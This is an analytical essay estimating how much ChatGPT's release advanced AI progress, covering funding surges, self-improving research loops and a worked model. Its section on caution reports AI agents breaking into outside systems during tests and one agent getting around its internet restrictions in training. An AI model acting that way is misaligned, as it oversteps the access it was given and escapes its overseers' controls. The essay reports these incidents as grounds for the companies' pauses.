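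The choice of tests may also make reasoning models look better than they are. One of Epoch AI's measures covers only mathematics, where a program can often check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. Similar gains may not appear in work where it is hard to say what a correct answer is.

The surge may still have contributed under this explanation, because extra money may have paid for the experiments that made reasoning models work. If laboratories found the method six months sooner because they had more staff and computing power, the jump in progress came earlier because of ChatGPT. The trend after the jump would also have been steeper only if the extra money kept the new method's budget growing faster than it otherwise would have.

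### AI that does AI research

Better AI can also speed up the research behind the next AI system, but this started too late to explain the breaks in 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its staff used chatbots from 2023 to 2025 for tasks such as writing short pieces of code, and didn't use agents that write whole files until 2025. The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, according to an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

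Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop can sustain an acceleration by itself, while human staff and computing power stay constant. The condition is

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

If returns are 1 and each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds 6.5 index points, one extra point of capability has to raise research effort by at least 15% to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

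They estimate the actual effect at 9% per index point, and so judge that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. In early 2025, studies of AI coding tools had found no clear gain in productivity. About 16 index points later, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude, which comes to about 9% a point if the gain compounds evenly.

The 9% is likely too high. People tend to overestimate such gains, and technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2 to 4% a point. Researchers' work is also only one input to research. If it makes up a third of the total and computing power the rest, a fourfold gain in that work raises total effort by about 3% a point.

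The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The conclusion that the loop falls short then depends on the reasons for thinking the 9% estimate is too high. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

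Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, explains that better AI can have a limited effect when research needs many different tasks, because the slowest ones hold back the rest. In his model, making machines 1% better speeds up progress by 1% times machines' share of the research budget. By this rule, if coding agents took 10% of a laboratory's budget, making them 10% better would speed up its research by about 1%. Larger gains come when AI takes over tasks that only people could do before.

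*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects: better software lets the same chips run more AI labour, and more capable AI shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. The paper's model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, so it covers only whether AI can replace human thinking in research.

METR tested AI agents on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly tuned version, but their contributions were small. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, then made little progress after a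 few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit.

Other evidence suggests the effect is growing. Anthropic compared how well people and Claude chose the next step in AI research. Claude's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Globaia also reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

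The simple equation predicts much less than a doubling from AI assistance. If researchers work four times as fast and their work is a third of the total, research effort rises by 59%, and with a β of 0.4 software progress is about 20% faster at first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software accounts for about half of recent AI progress, which would make overall progress about 10% faster. Either AI does more of the research than these figures assume, or the growth of Anthropic's staff and computing power explains much of the doubling.

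Two of the paper's nine authors discuss it in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They call the effect of better AI on software progress the most uncertain link in the chain, describe their calibration as a very loose first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What data would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different patterns.

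| Explanation | Where progress should be faster | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed inputs | In all kinds of models, in proportion to each laboratory's research inputs one or two years earlier | Research staff and computing power for experiments, by laboratory and year |
| Reasoning models | Only in models trained to reason, and mostly on tasks with checkable answers | Computing power spent on each stage of training |
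| AI doing research | Mainly since 2025, at laboratories that use the most capable AI, on research that is cheap to check | Spending on AI agents for research, and trials of what they add |

The laboratories have most of these figures but publish few. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of the research budget goes to running AI agents. They also consider estimates of training computing power since 2024 uncertain, so nobody can say how fast software has improved since then.

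Fast progress alone doesn't show what caused it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI feeds back into research with how quickly further progress gets harder. More productive human researchers can speed up the field without strengthening this feedback, and the feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates. The paper proposes measuring the feedback directly, including how much of each improvement carries over to the next system and how long each development cycle takes.

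Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they improve the software. They concede that testing ideas at the scale of the leading models would cost as much as training one. A commenter on their post doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research and preferred to study directly what keeps AI from doing the tasks.

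Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answer for both would give a direct estimate of β. If a manager expects software to improve 32% faster, β is 0.4, and if 41% faster, it is 0.5. The other two answers would show how well chips can replace researchers. Managers may guess badly, but the exponent in GATE has no firmer basis.

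## Whether a surge in spending lasts

Extra money, people and chips preserve or extend a lead only while the field keeps them. Four years after ChatGPT's release, nobody can yet observe whether the field will keep them. But several earlier surges in research money have ended, and economists have followed some of them for decades.

### Research contracts in the Second World War

From 1940 to 1945, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed 2,254 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Before the war, the government had paid for very little research outside agriculture. The contractors' work included radar and the mass production of penicillin. The office closed after the war.

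Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the lasting effects of the wartime spending. They grouped patents into clusters by county and area of technology, and measured how strongly the war had affected each cluster by the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had paid for. They then compared patenting across clusters from 1930 to 1970.

Before 1940, clusters that later received a lot of OSRD money grew no faster than those that received little. Patenting in the heavily funded clusters jumped during the war, fell back briefly, and then climbed until the data end. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD money.

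In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard ran the radar laboratories, patents in computing and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during World War II and then returned to their prewar level. By 1965 the county was producing more than ten times as many of these patents as before the war. An observer in the late 1940s could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the surge had no lasting effect.

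Continued federal money does not seem to explain the growth, although the Cold War brought a great deal of it. OSRD's effect was about the same in clusters with high and low government funding after the war. Patents that cited wartime inventions account for almost none of the growth, and most of it came from companies that had not held OSRD patents. Companies moved in from other places and other technologies, new ones started, and the largest patent holder's share of each cluster fell. The effect was about twice as large where there was a leading university. Gross and Sampat conclude that these places had gained enough researchers and companies to attract more without further help.

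OSRD money had a visible lasting effect only in counties that already had many inventors, not in the 95% of counties with the fewest patents in the 1930s. Clusters with little wartime funding also declined after the war, so some of the research may simply have moved.

Moving research from one county to another does not speed up a field, so Gross and Sampat also compared the United States with Britain and France. In the classes of technology that OSRD had funded most, patenting rose over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries. This is good evidence that the surge changed what Americans invented, but weaker evidence that the world progressed faster, because some of that inventing might otherwise have happened abroad.

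### The space race

The American space programme spent far more, but economists have found much less lasting effect from it. NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars. Its contractors employed 30,500 people in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965. By 1988, NASA and its contractors together employed 52,224 people, about an eighth of their combined total in 1965.

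NASA chose companies that already had useful skills, so in a simple comparison, growth that those skills might have produced anyway would look like an effect of its money. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) avoids this by using declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to establish what a space programme needed. It uses American patents from before 1958 to identify the industries and counties that already worked on this technology. It then compares these with other industries and places, before and after the space race began, using manufacturing data from 1947 to 1992.

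Employment and capital in the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50%, but the study detected no gains in neighbouring counties or in other industries in the same county. In the published paper, each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents. That is below the 60 to 80 cents that economists usually find for government spending, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. The 2023 working paper estimated $1.60, so the result is sensitive to the method. Neither version found evidence that the research made other companies more productive.

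The effects were also not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s and 1970s, which would be surprising if the programme had produced ideas that took time to spread. Kantor says in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the space race combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development" of them, which is a shift in the terms used here. The study leaves out universities, NASA's own centres and everything outside manufacturing, so it probably misses some benefits.

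Both studies can be right, since one counts patents and the other counts factory output. But the programmes also differed in ways that could explain why one kept growing. OSRD paid for radar and electronics, which thousands of companies could later use and sell, and much of the work took place at universities. NASA was nearly the only customer for a moon rocket, and universities accounted for 1.7% of the people working on its programme in 1965.

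### When growth in funding stops

A surge in funding can do damage even if the money isn't withdrawn afterward. Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress raised the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 76% after inflation. The budget had grown by 40% in the previous ten years. The yearly increases then shrank to 3% in 2004 and to nothing by 2007, when the budget was worth 6.6% less after inflation than in 2004.

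Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) describe how this affected scientists in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* During the boom, laboratories hired many young researchers on temporary contracts, while the number of senior scientists running laboratories barely changed. When funding growth stopped, more people were competing for fewer grants. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate fell from 35% to 24% for scientists who had held an NIH grant before, and from 20.5% to 14.7% for first-time applicants.

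Clear gains in research are hard to find. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, although the NIH budget was growing much faster. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, or how good they would have been. They suspect the NIH got less research for its money by spending it so quickly, partly because some of it went to higher pay.

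They explain the damage with a model that economists normally apply to factories. If K is the number of working scientists, I the number who enter each year and δ the share who leave,

K this year = I + (1 − δ) · K last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, 5% leave every year, and funders want to double it in five years. It must add 200 a year and replace those who leave, so it takes in 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 a year. Openings fall by about two thirds even though funders have cut nothing, and the students who started training during the boom finish just as openings become scarce.

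### The collapse of expert systems

AI had its own surge in the 1980s, which also began with a visible success. Companies had started to use *expert systems*, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. One of the first to succeed commercially, R1, worked out which parts belonged in a customer's computer order. According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in the late 1980s, and the Japanese government committed more than $1.3 billion to a ten-year plan for intelligent machines. The US government responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, according to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

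The systems worked poorly in situations their rules did not cover, and companies found them expensive to maintain. Many ran on Lisp machines, computers built for the programming language that AI researchers preferred. In 1987 ordinary desktop computers from Apple and IBM became more powerful than the best Lisp machines, and the market for AI hardware collapsed, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018). Funding and interest then fell for years, a period researchers call an *AI winter*.

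Disappointing products were probably not the only cause. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises an account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who argues that the American government's cuts to AI research in the 1970s helped create the conditions for the slump a decade later. He also argues that AI researchers distanced themselves from expert systems while the systems were succeeding in industry, and favoured topics that were making less progress.

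These are histories with no comparison group, so they can't show how much AI research the boom added or how much of it survived. Sevilla and colleagues' data give some indirect evidence against a lasting effect. Until 2010, training compute grew only about as fast as chips improved, as one would expect if the boom caused no lasting increase in computing power for AI. But the data include too few systems from those decades to rule out a small increase.

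### What outlasted the money

| Surge | What happened to the funding | What lasted | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime research | Its agency closed after the war | Clusters of companies and researchers, still growing in 1970 | The wartime peak in patents |
| Space race | Peaked in 1966, then fell | Larger space industries in a few places | Most of the jobs |
| NIH doubling | Growth stopped in 2004, then a fall after inflation | A larger number of trained scientists | Grants and openings for the young ones |
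| Expert systems | Billions of dollars, then a slump | Some methods and tools | The market for specialised computers |

The wartime surge lasted because people who had never received its money also invested in the same places and technologies. In the other cases, most of the activity depended on a single funder or on customers who lost interest. For AI, it therefore matters who would pay for research if current investors cut back. Revenue from customers would be the most dependable source, as long as customers find the products worth their full cost.

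A larger workforce also has less lasting effect if its members cannot get jobs in the field. AI has an advantage over biomedicine here, because AI researchers who lose their jobs could work as software engineers in many industries. They would no longer be doing AI research, but laboratories could hire them back much faster than universities could train replacements.

Universities may be a weak point. They strengthened the wartime clusters and trained the next generation, but AI companies are now hiring away the people who teach. If the boom ended, the professors might return, but the field would still lack the students they would have taught.

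### How long AI's purchases last

Buildings, grid connections and trained people can be useful for decades, but chips last only a few years. Suppose a chip lasts five years and a building 25, and both wear out evenly. If a company splits its spending equally between the two, 40% of what it bought is left after five years. If three quarters goes to chips, only 20% is left. Microsoft shifted from the first split to roughly the second within a year, so each dollar it spends buys more computing power now but leaves less after five years.

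Chips lose their value faster than they wear out. Computing power per dollar nearly doubled in 2025, so a company could match a year-old purchase for about half the price. A similar improvement in ordinary computers destroyed the market for Lisp machines. AI chips are less vulnerable in one respect, because laboratories could still rent old ones cheaply for experiments.

The effect of a one-off purchase also fades as the rest of the field grows. Suppose an advance leads companies to double the field's computing power at once, and everything else continues as it would have. If computing power would have grown 2.5-fold a year without the advance, the extra chips add only 6% after three years, even if they all still work. If the number of researchers would have grown by 20% a year, a one-off doubling of researchers still adds 58% after three years. A surge in trained people therefore lasts longer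 than a surge in chips, because people stay useful for longer and their number grows more slowly.

The NIH arithmetic also applies to chips. Suppose companies own 100 units of computing power, retire 20 each year and want to double what they have, so they buy 120. The next year they own 200 and retire 40. If they now want only 25% more, they buy 90. Purchases have fallen by a quarter even though computing power is still growing by a quarter. A cut in capital expenditure would hurt chip makers badly, but it need not leave AI researchers with less computing power.

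### A surge that collapses

If spending collapses after the surge, ChatGPT's effect depends on whether the boom after a later release would have collapsed too. Suppose, as before, that spending climbs over two years to double what it would have been without a surge, but then falls all the way back in the third year. If another release would have started the same boom and bust 104 days later, ChatGPT raises spending by about 10% on the way up. On the way down, spending is about 18% lower than it would have been without ChatGPT, because the slump would have started later. Measured in logarithms, the gains and losses cancel out over the whole cycle.

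In the simple equation, with fourfold growth of inputs and β at 0.5, the field is about 19 days ahead after two years. A little over a year later, it is about two weeks behind, and then the gap slowly closes. An early boom that ends in an early bust can briefly leave a field behind where it would have been.

The result is different if something unrelated to AI, such as a financial crisis, ends the boom. Spending would then fall on the same date in both worlds, and the field would have benefited from starting 104 days earlier. The field would keep any people and companies that outlasted the crisis.

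### Financing in late 2026

Several estimates put the large cloud companies' capital expenditure above $1 trillion in 2027. The four largest would reach that by raising theirs about 37% from the 2026 forecast, half the growth rate of 2026. But their spending now exceeds their operating cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in before it pays for long-lived assets. They have to cover the difference with savings, loans or new shares, so the opinions of outside investors matter more than they did in 2023.

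Those opinions worsened quickly in the autumn. Bank of America surveyed fund managers between 6 and 12 November, and 52% expected a large AI cloud company to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. The share had been 30% in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*, which also reports that 34% of the managers named an AI bubble as the main extreme risk to markets. Another 31% named a credit event at one of the cloud companies, such as a failure to repay debt.

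Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that a record net 38% thought companies were investing too much. This is normally the share who think companies invest too much minus the share who think they invest too little. An index of chip makers' shares had fallen by 27% since early October. Morgan Stanley's strategists were more optimistic and thought the AI boom could make 2027 a good year to take risks.

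The same survey was a poor predictor of spending a year earlier. In November 2025 its respondents also complained of overinvestment, and Bank of America's strategists titled their note "Slow down, hyperscalers" (Asianet Newsable, *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*). The four largest companies then planned about 75% more spending for 2026. The new survey deserves somewhat more weight because its question is more specific and the companies now need outside money.

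Even a correct forecast of whether any company will announce a cut would show little about total spending. If five companies each had an independent 14% chance of announcing one, the chance of at least one announcement would be more than 50%. Either of Microsoft's two reductions to its 2026 spending forecast might have counted as a cut, although the company said its plans had not changed.

Long contracts, such as Microsoft's data-centre leases and Anthropic's commitments to buy computing, also prevent companies from cutting spending as quickly as Congress could change the NIH's budget. But if revenue disappoints, these obligations could turn a slowdown into the credit event that fund managers fear.

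How quickly a pause in growth would undo the surge depends heavily on the baseline. If Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft kept their spending at the 2026 level, a baseline that rises by 21% a year would catch up in about three and a half years, while one that rises by 32% would catch up in about seven months. Spending is barely above the faster-rising baseline, and fund managers already expect the kind of change that would end the surge measured against it.

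### When visible capability brings caution

So far a visible advance has always drawn more inputs into the field, but in 2026 it also led companies to hold back. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and in August it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

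OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and Reuters reported that it had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

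Such pauses have little direct effect on the field if they are short. Suppose OpenAI has a fifth of the field's research inputs and stops using all of them for two weeks, while everyone else continues. With β at 0.5, the field loses about a day and a half of progress. If OpenAI stopped for three months, the field would lose about ten days. Real pauses slow the field less, because researchers can do other work in the meantime and the chips can still be used afterwards.

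The four large cloud companies kept raising their spending steeply in the third quarter of 2026, even though most of these pauses began then. The companies were limiting how they used their computing power and what they released, but they kept buying more of it. That builds up an overhang of computing power, which would let them catch up quickly once they lifted the restrictions.

An agreement to slow down could have a larger effect. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said that the United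 States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The only definite promise was the commitment on evaluators, which does not limit spending or computing power.

Whether caution shrinks the lead that ChatGPT gave the field depends on what triggers the caution. If companies pause when their models reach a dangerous level of capability, then without ChatGPT the field would have reached that level later and paused for just as long, so later milestones still come earlier by the original lead. The lead would shrink only if companies reacted more strongly than they would have to the same capability at a later date, for instance because they had had less time to prepare safeguards.

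## A worked estimate of how far ChatGPT moved AI progress

The first attempts to estimate ChatGPT's effect date from early 2023, when companies had spent almost none of the money it would attract. The most detailed is the exchange between Habryka and Christiano in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. They disagreed less by the end, and most of their steps can be checked with the small model.

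### How $10 billion became a few weeks

Habryka started by guessing that ChatGPT had been worth about $10 billion of investment in AI research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano had two objections.

One was replaceability, since Christiano thought the next impressive release would have brought in most of the $10 billion anyway, a little later. He judged his own work the same way, making a "wild" guess in a footnote that his part in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

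His other objection was that AI investment in 2023 also depended on OpenAI's existence, the invention of the transformer (the network design behind language models), Google's early reluctance to build larger models and Microsoft's willingness to pay for them. If each of these causes gets as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, together they explain far more variation in investment than there was.

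Christiano therefore asked how much investment there was and how much it varied. Habryka answered with guesses:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| All investment in AI in 2023 | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Variation between years, about 50% of that | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Half of the variation, due to products such as ChatGPT | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| $10 billion as a share of the product-related variation | 20% | 8% |

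Habryka thought 8 to 20% was about right for by far the most successful AI product of recent years, and said even 40% wouldn't seem crazy.

Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting. Christiano accepted that $10 billion on top of $200 to $500 billion is a rise of 2 to 5%. He guessed that this would bring forward AGI (AI about as capable as people in all areas) by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he thought holding ChatGPT back would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

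He gave no calculation, but the small model produces similar numbers. If inputs grow 65% a year, β is 0.5, and a permanent rise adds 2 to 5% to inputs, the field is about one to three weeks ahead after four years and two to five weeks ahead in the long run. If the rise lasts only one year, the field is three to eight days ahead at the end of that year.

Habryka accepted the percentages but thought the extra money would matter more than average. Much AI investment pays for applications, and he had long guessed that a dollar spent on them speeds up AGI about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed at AGI. He expected a good part of ChatGPT's $10 billion to go to such research, so he multiplied the money's effect by three to five. That turns Christiano's one to two weeks into three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between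 companies, and his final estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

In the model, Habryka's multiplier of three to five means 6 to 25% more research inputs, which puts the field 4 to 15 weeks ahead after four years. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about where the money went. His multiplier was a guess, and later data give some reason to doubt it, since OpenAI used a smaller share of its computing power for research in 2025 than in 2024.

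Christiano then corrected his own adding-up objection. Variances of independent causes add up to the total, but their effects don't. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion:

100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

Each cause would explain only 1% of the variance. By the same reasoning, if the product-related amounts in Habryka's table are read as standard deviations, ChatGPT has to explain 0.6% to 4% of the variance, instead of 8% to 20% of the variation. Habryka agreed that he had been doing the calculation a bit wrong, and the correction made his $10 billion figure easier to believe.

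Another commenter pointed out that when causes depend on each other, their effects can add up to more than the total, even if each is measured correctly. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each founder's effect is the company's full value, and the two effects sum to twice that. ChatGPT and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI may be related in this way. Neither point addresses replaceability, because a cause can have a large effect this year and still only have brought forward money that would have come later.

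Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after reading that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history, a claim based on UBS's estimate of 100 million monthly users. If the increase applied to his estimate in weeks as well as in dollars, his range became 12 to 24 weeks. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, preferred a figure of 30 million users after two months, which came from two people with knowledge of OpenAI's numbers. That growth is still extraordinary, but it gives less reason to raise the estimate.

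### Whether an earlier release compounds

A different forum debate in 2023 produced much larger estimates. One participant argued that releasing a product some months early brings advanced AI forward by at least that many months. Investment, demand for chips and new talent all come sooner, and AI also speeds up AI research, so the gain should grow. The participant guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to advanced AI by three to five months, mostly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early.

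The reply was that nearly all of these things would have happened anyway, because releases and demonstrations that excite investors were bound to come. Bringing them all forward by three months brings the outcome forward by three months at most. The reply also assumed that GPT-4 would have been released on the same date without ChatGPT. In the few months between the two releases, most of the progress came from companies that already had plenty of money and were working at close to full speed, so GPT-4 would have been just as impressive without ChatGPT.

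The small model supports the reply as long as the later surge is the same as the actual one. The gain exceeds the delay only if the later surge is smaller or grows more slowly. That is possible, but compounding alone doesn't cause it, because growth also compounds in the world without ChatGPT.

One forum writer thought that if OpenAI had never bet on GPT-3 and RLHF, the world would have got something like ChatGPT three to seven years later. That scenario removes OpenAI's research as well as the release, so the guess can't serve as the delay for ChatGPT alone. Another writer thought Google and others were about six months from their own releases, which can serve as that delay. Six months after ChatGPT's release falls between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 2.

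In a podcast quoted by New Savanna (2024), the well-known researcher François Chollet guessed that OpenAI had instead set progress towards AGI back by probably five to ten years. He said that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that the excitement it caused had drawn money and people into language models, which he considers a detour.

Chollet was judging OpenAI as a whole, and his number depends on language models being the wrong route. The small model can't test this because it measures how fast the field moves along the route it has taken. His first reason matters even if he is wrong about language models. A laboratory that can't read its rivals' results has to repeat some of their work, so some of the extra money after 2022 paid for knowledge that companies used to get free.

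### The estimate in six steps

The spending record now allows a calculation that was impossible in early 2023. Its inputs are a delay, two growth rates, a value for β and an assumption about how long the surge lasts.

1. Choose the release that would otherwise have set off the surge, and count the days. GPT-4 is the most plausible candidate, so the delay D is 104 days, or 0.285 years. OpenAI itself seems to have expected competition soon, because, according to the press report that Willison summarises, it released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies.

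2. Estimate how fast inputs grow without a surge and with one. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft suggests about 20% a year before ChatGPT and about 65% since 2024. In logarithms, g = ln 1.20 = 0.182 and g′ = ln 1.65 = 0.501. Growth has not slowed noticeably since. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against the $155.1 billion that its trend line had predicted.

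3. Turn the delay into extra inputs. For 104 days, inputs grow at 65% a year in the actual world and at 20% in the world without ChatGPT. Then the later surge begins, both worlds grow at 65%, and the gap stays where it is. It equals D × (g′ − g) = 0.285 × 0.319 = 0.091 in logarithms, so ChatGPT leaves the field with 9.5% more inputs on any given date.

4. Turn the extra inputs into time. Inputs that grow 65% a year take 0.091 / 0.501 = 0.181 years, or 2.2 months, to rise by 9.5%. The world without ChatGPT therefore has the same inputs 2.2 months later, and the lead can't go above that.

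5. Use β to work out how much of the 2.2 months has arrived. The simple equation, dx/dt ≈ β(n − gx), applies with n = 0.091 and with g′ in place of g, because the counterfactual path also grows at 65% once its own surge has begun. The share of the final lead that the field has gained after t years is 1 − e^(−βg′t). With β at 0.5, this is 53% after three years and 63% after four.

6. Decide how long the faster growth lasts. The first five steps assume that it continues in both worlds.

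Steps 3 to 5 fit into one line:

lead after t years ≈ D × (1 − g/g′) × (1 − e^(−βg′t))

The estimated lead is about five weeks in November 2025 and six weeks in November 2026. The exact equation gives nearly the same figures. The lead grows slowly, by about 1.4 days a month in the first year, because a field with 9.5% more inputs moves only about 4.5% faster.

Comparing speeds confirms the arithmetic. With these growth rates and β at 0.5, the field moves about 1.5 times as fast after three years of the surge as it would have without one. Without ChatGPT, the field would have spent 104 more days at the old speed before its surge began. The actual field makes the same amount of progress later, at the higher speed, in 69 days, which saves 35 days, or five weeks.

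This also explains why the lead is smaller than the delay. The field could have gained the full 104 days only if it had made no progress before the surge.

The sixth step can change the result substantially. If growth falls back to 20% a year after four years of surge, the effect depends on when the later surge would have ended. If it too would have lasted four years, ending 104 days after the actual one, the input gap closes and the lead shrinks from six weeks to about four over the next four years. But if a financial crisis or a shortage of cash ends both surges on the same day, the 9.5% gap becomes permanent while spending grows slowly. The lead then doubles to about 12 weeks over the same period and eventually approaches six months.

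The second ending has become more plausible now that the large cloud companies need outside money for part of their building.

### Three cases

The first case assumes that ChatGPT only brought the surge forward. In the second case, it also made the surge permanently larger. For example, some companies that entered in early 2023 would otherwise never have entered, and they add a further 10% to the field's inputs. In the third case, ChatGPT permanently raised the growth rate of inputs. Without it, the later surge would have raised growth to 60% a year instead of 65%, perhaps because fewer companies would have been racing each other.

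| Case | Lead after 4 years | Lead after 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge brought forward by 104 days | 1.4 months | 2.0 months | 2.2 months |
| Brought forward and permanently 10% larger | 2.8 months | 4.1 months | 4.5 months |
| Brought forward, then permanently faster growth | 2.4 months | 6.7 months | grows by 0.8 months a year |

Only the third case is a lasting speedup, and after four years its lead is smaller than the second case's. The two leads differ by less than two weeks in late 2026, a gap too small for any measure of AI capability to detect. Arguing that ChatGPT permanently sped up the field therefore requires evidence about the later surge, such as records showing that companies chose larger yearly budget increases because of rivals who would otherwise have stayed out.

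If no other release had ever set off a surge, inputs would still be growing at 20% a year without ChatGPT, and its release would have put the field about 16 months ahead after four years. A before-and-after comparison of spending gives this estimate. It is far outside the range in the table, and more than ten times the estimate for the case where GPT-4 would have set off a surge instead.

### Which assumption matters most

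The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as in the first case, which gives six weeks after four years.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternative | Lead after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the next trigger | 104 days | 223 days (Claude 2) | 12 weeks |
| | | 371 days (Gemini Pro) | 20 weeks |
| Size of the later surge | the same | 10% fewer inputs | 12 weeks |
| | | 10% more inputs | none |
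| Growth without a surge | 20% a year | none | 9 weeks |
| | | 32% a year | 4 weeks |
| Growth with the surge | 65% a year | 31% a year | 2 weeks |
| | | 72% a year | 7 weeks |
| β | 0.5 | 0.14 | 2 weeks |
| | | 1 | 8 weeks |
| What counts as inputs | capital expenditure | computing power, growing 2.5-fold a year | 4 weeks |
| | | AI budgets alone, growing about 120% a year | 9 weeks |

The delay and the size of the later surge matter most to the estimate, and nobody can observe either. The lead is almost proportional to the delay, so a delay of a year instead of 104 days would more than triple it. The lead would disappear if the later surge had brought in 10% more inputs than the actual one, and double if it had brought in 10% fewer. An overhang could easily produce a difference of that size.

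β matters less than one might expect. Between the values of 0.4 and 0.5, the difference is less than a week after four years.

Measuring computing power instead of dollars also changes the lead little so far. Under this row's assumptions, ChatGPT added the same 9.5%, but computing power without ChatGPT would have grown 2.5-fold a year because chips were also improving. The long-run lead is then about five weeks instead of nine and a half, because the world without ChatGPT would make up a 9.5% shortage sooner.

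The shape of the surge is a more serious problem. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales also fit a single jump in 2023, to about 2.4 times the old level. In that case, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have set off the same jump 104 days later, and the difference in inputs would have disappeared by spring 2024. In the model, the lead then peaks at about four weeks and shrinks to one week by late 2026.

Some of the apparent acceleration in capital expenditure could come from adding a fast-growing budget to a slow-growing one. Suppose a group of companies spends $13 billion on AI and $115 billion on everything else in 2022, and that AI spending doubles every year while the rest grows by 10%. Total spending then grows by 19% in 2023 and by 46% in 2026, even though neither part's growth rate has changed. The real companies' spending grew faster and more suddenly than this, but an estimate based on total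 spending probably still exaggerates how much AI inputs accelerated.

Data-centre budgets would be a better basis, and Platformonomics reports them for Amazon. Capital expenditure at Amazon's cloud division fell in 2023, doubled in 2024 and rose by 81% to $96.5 billion in 2025. That is faster than the 65% in the calculation, and the division's figures exclude most of Amazon's spending on warehouses. But they cover only one company and include spending on ordinary servers.

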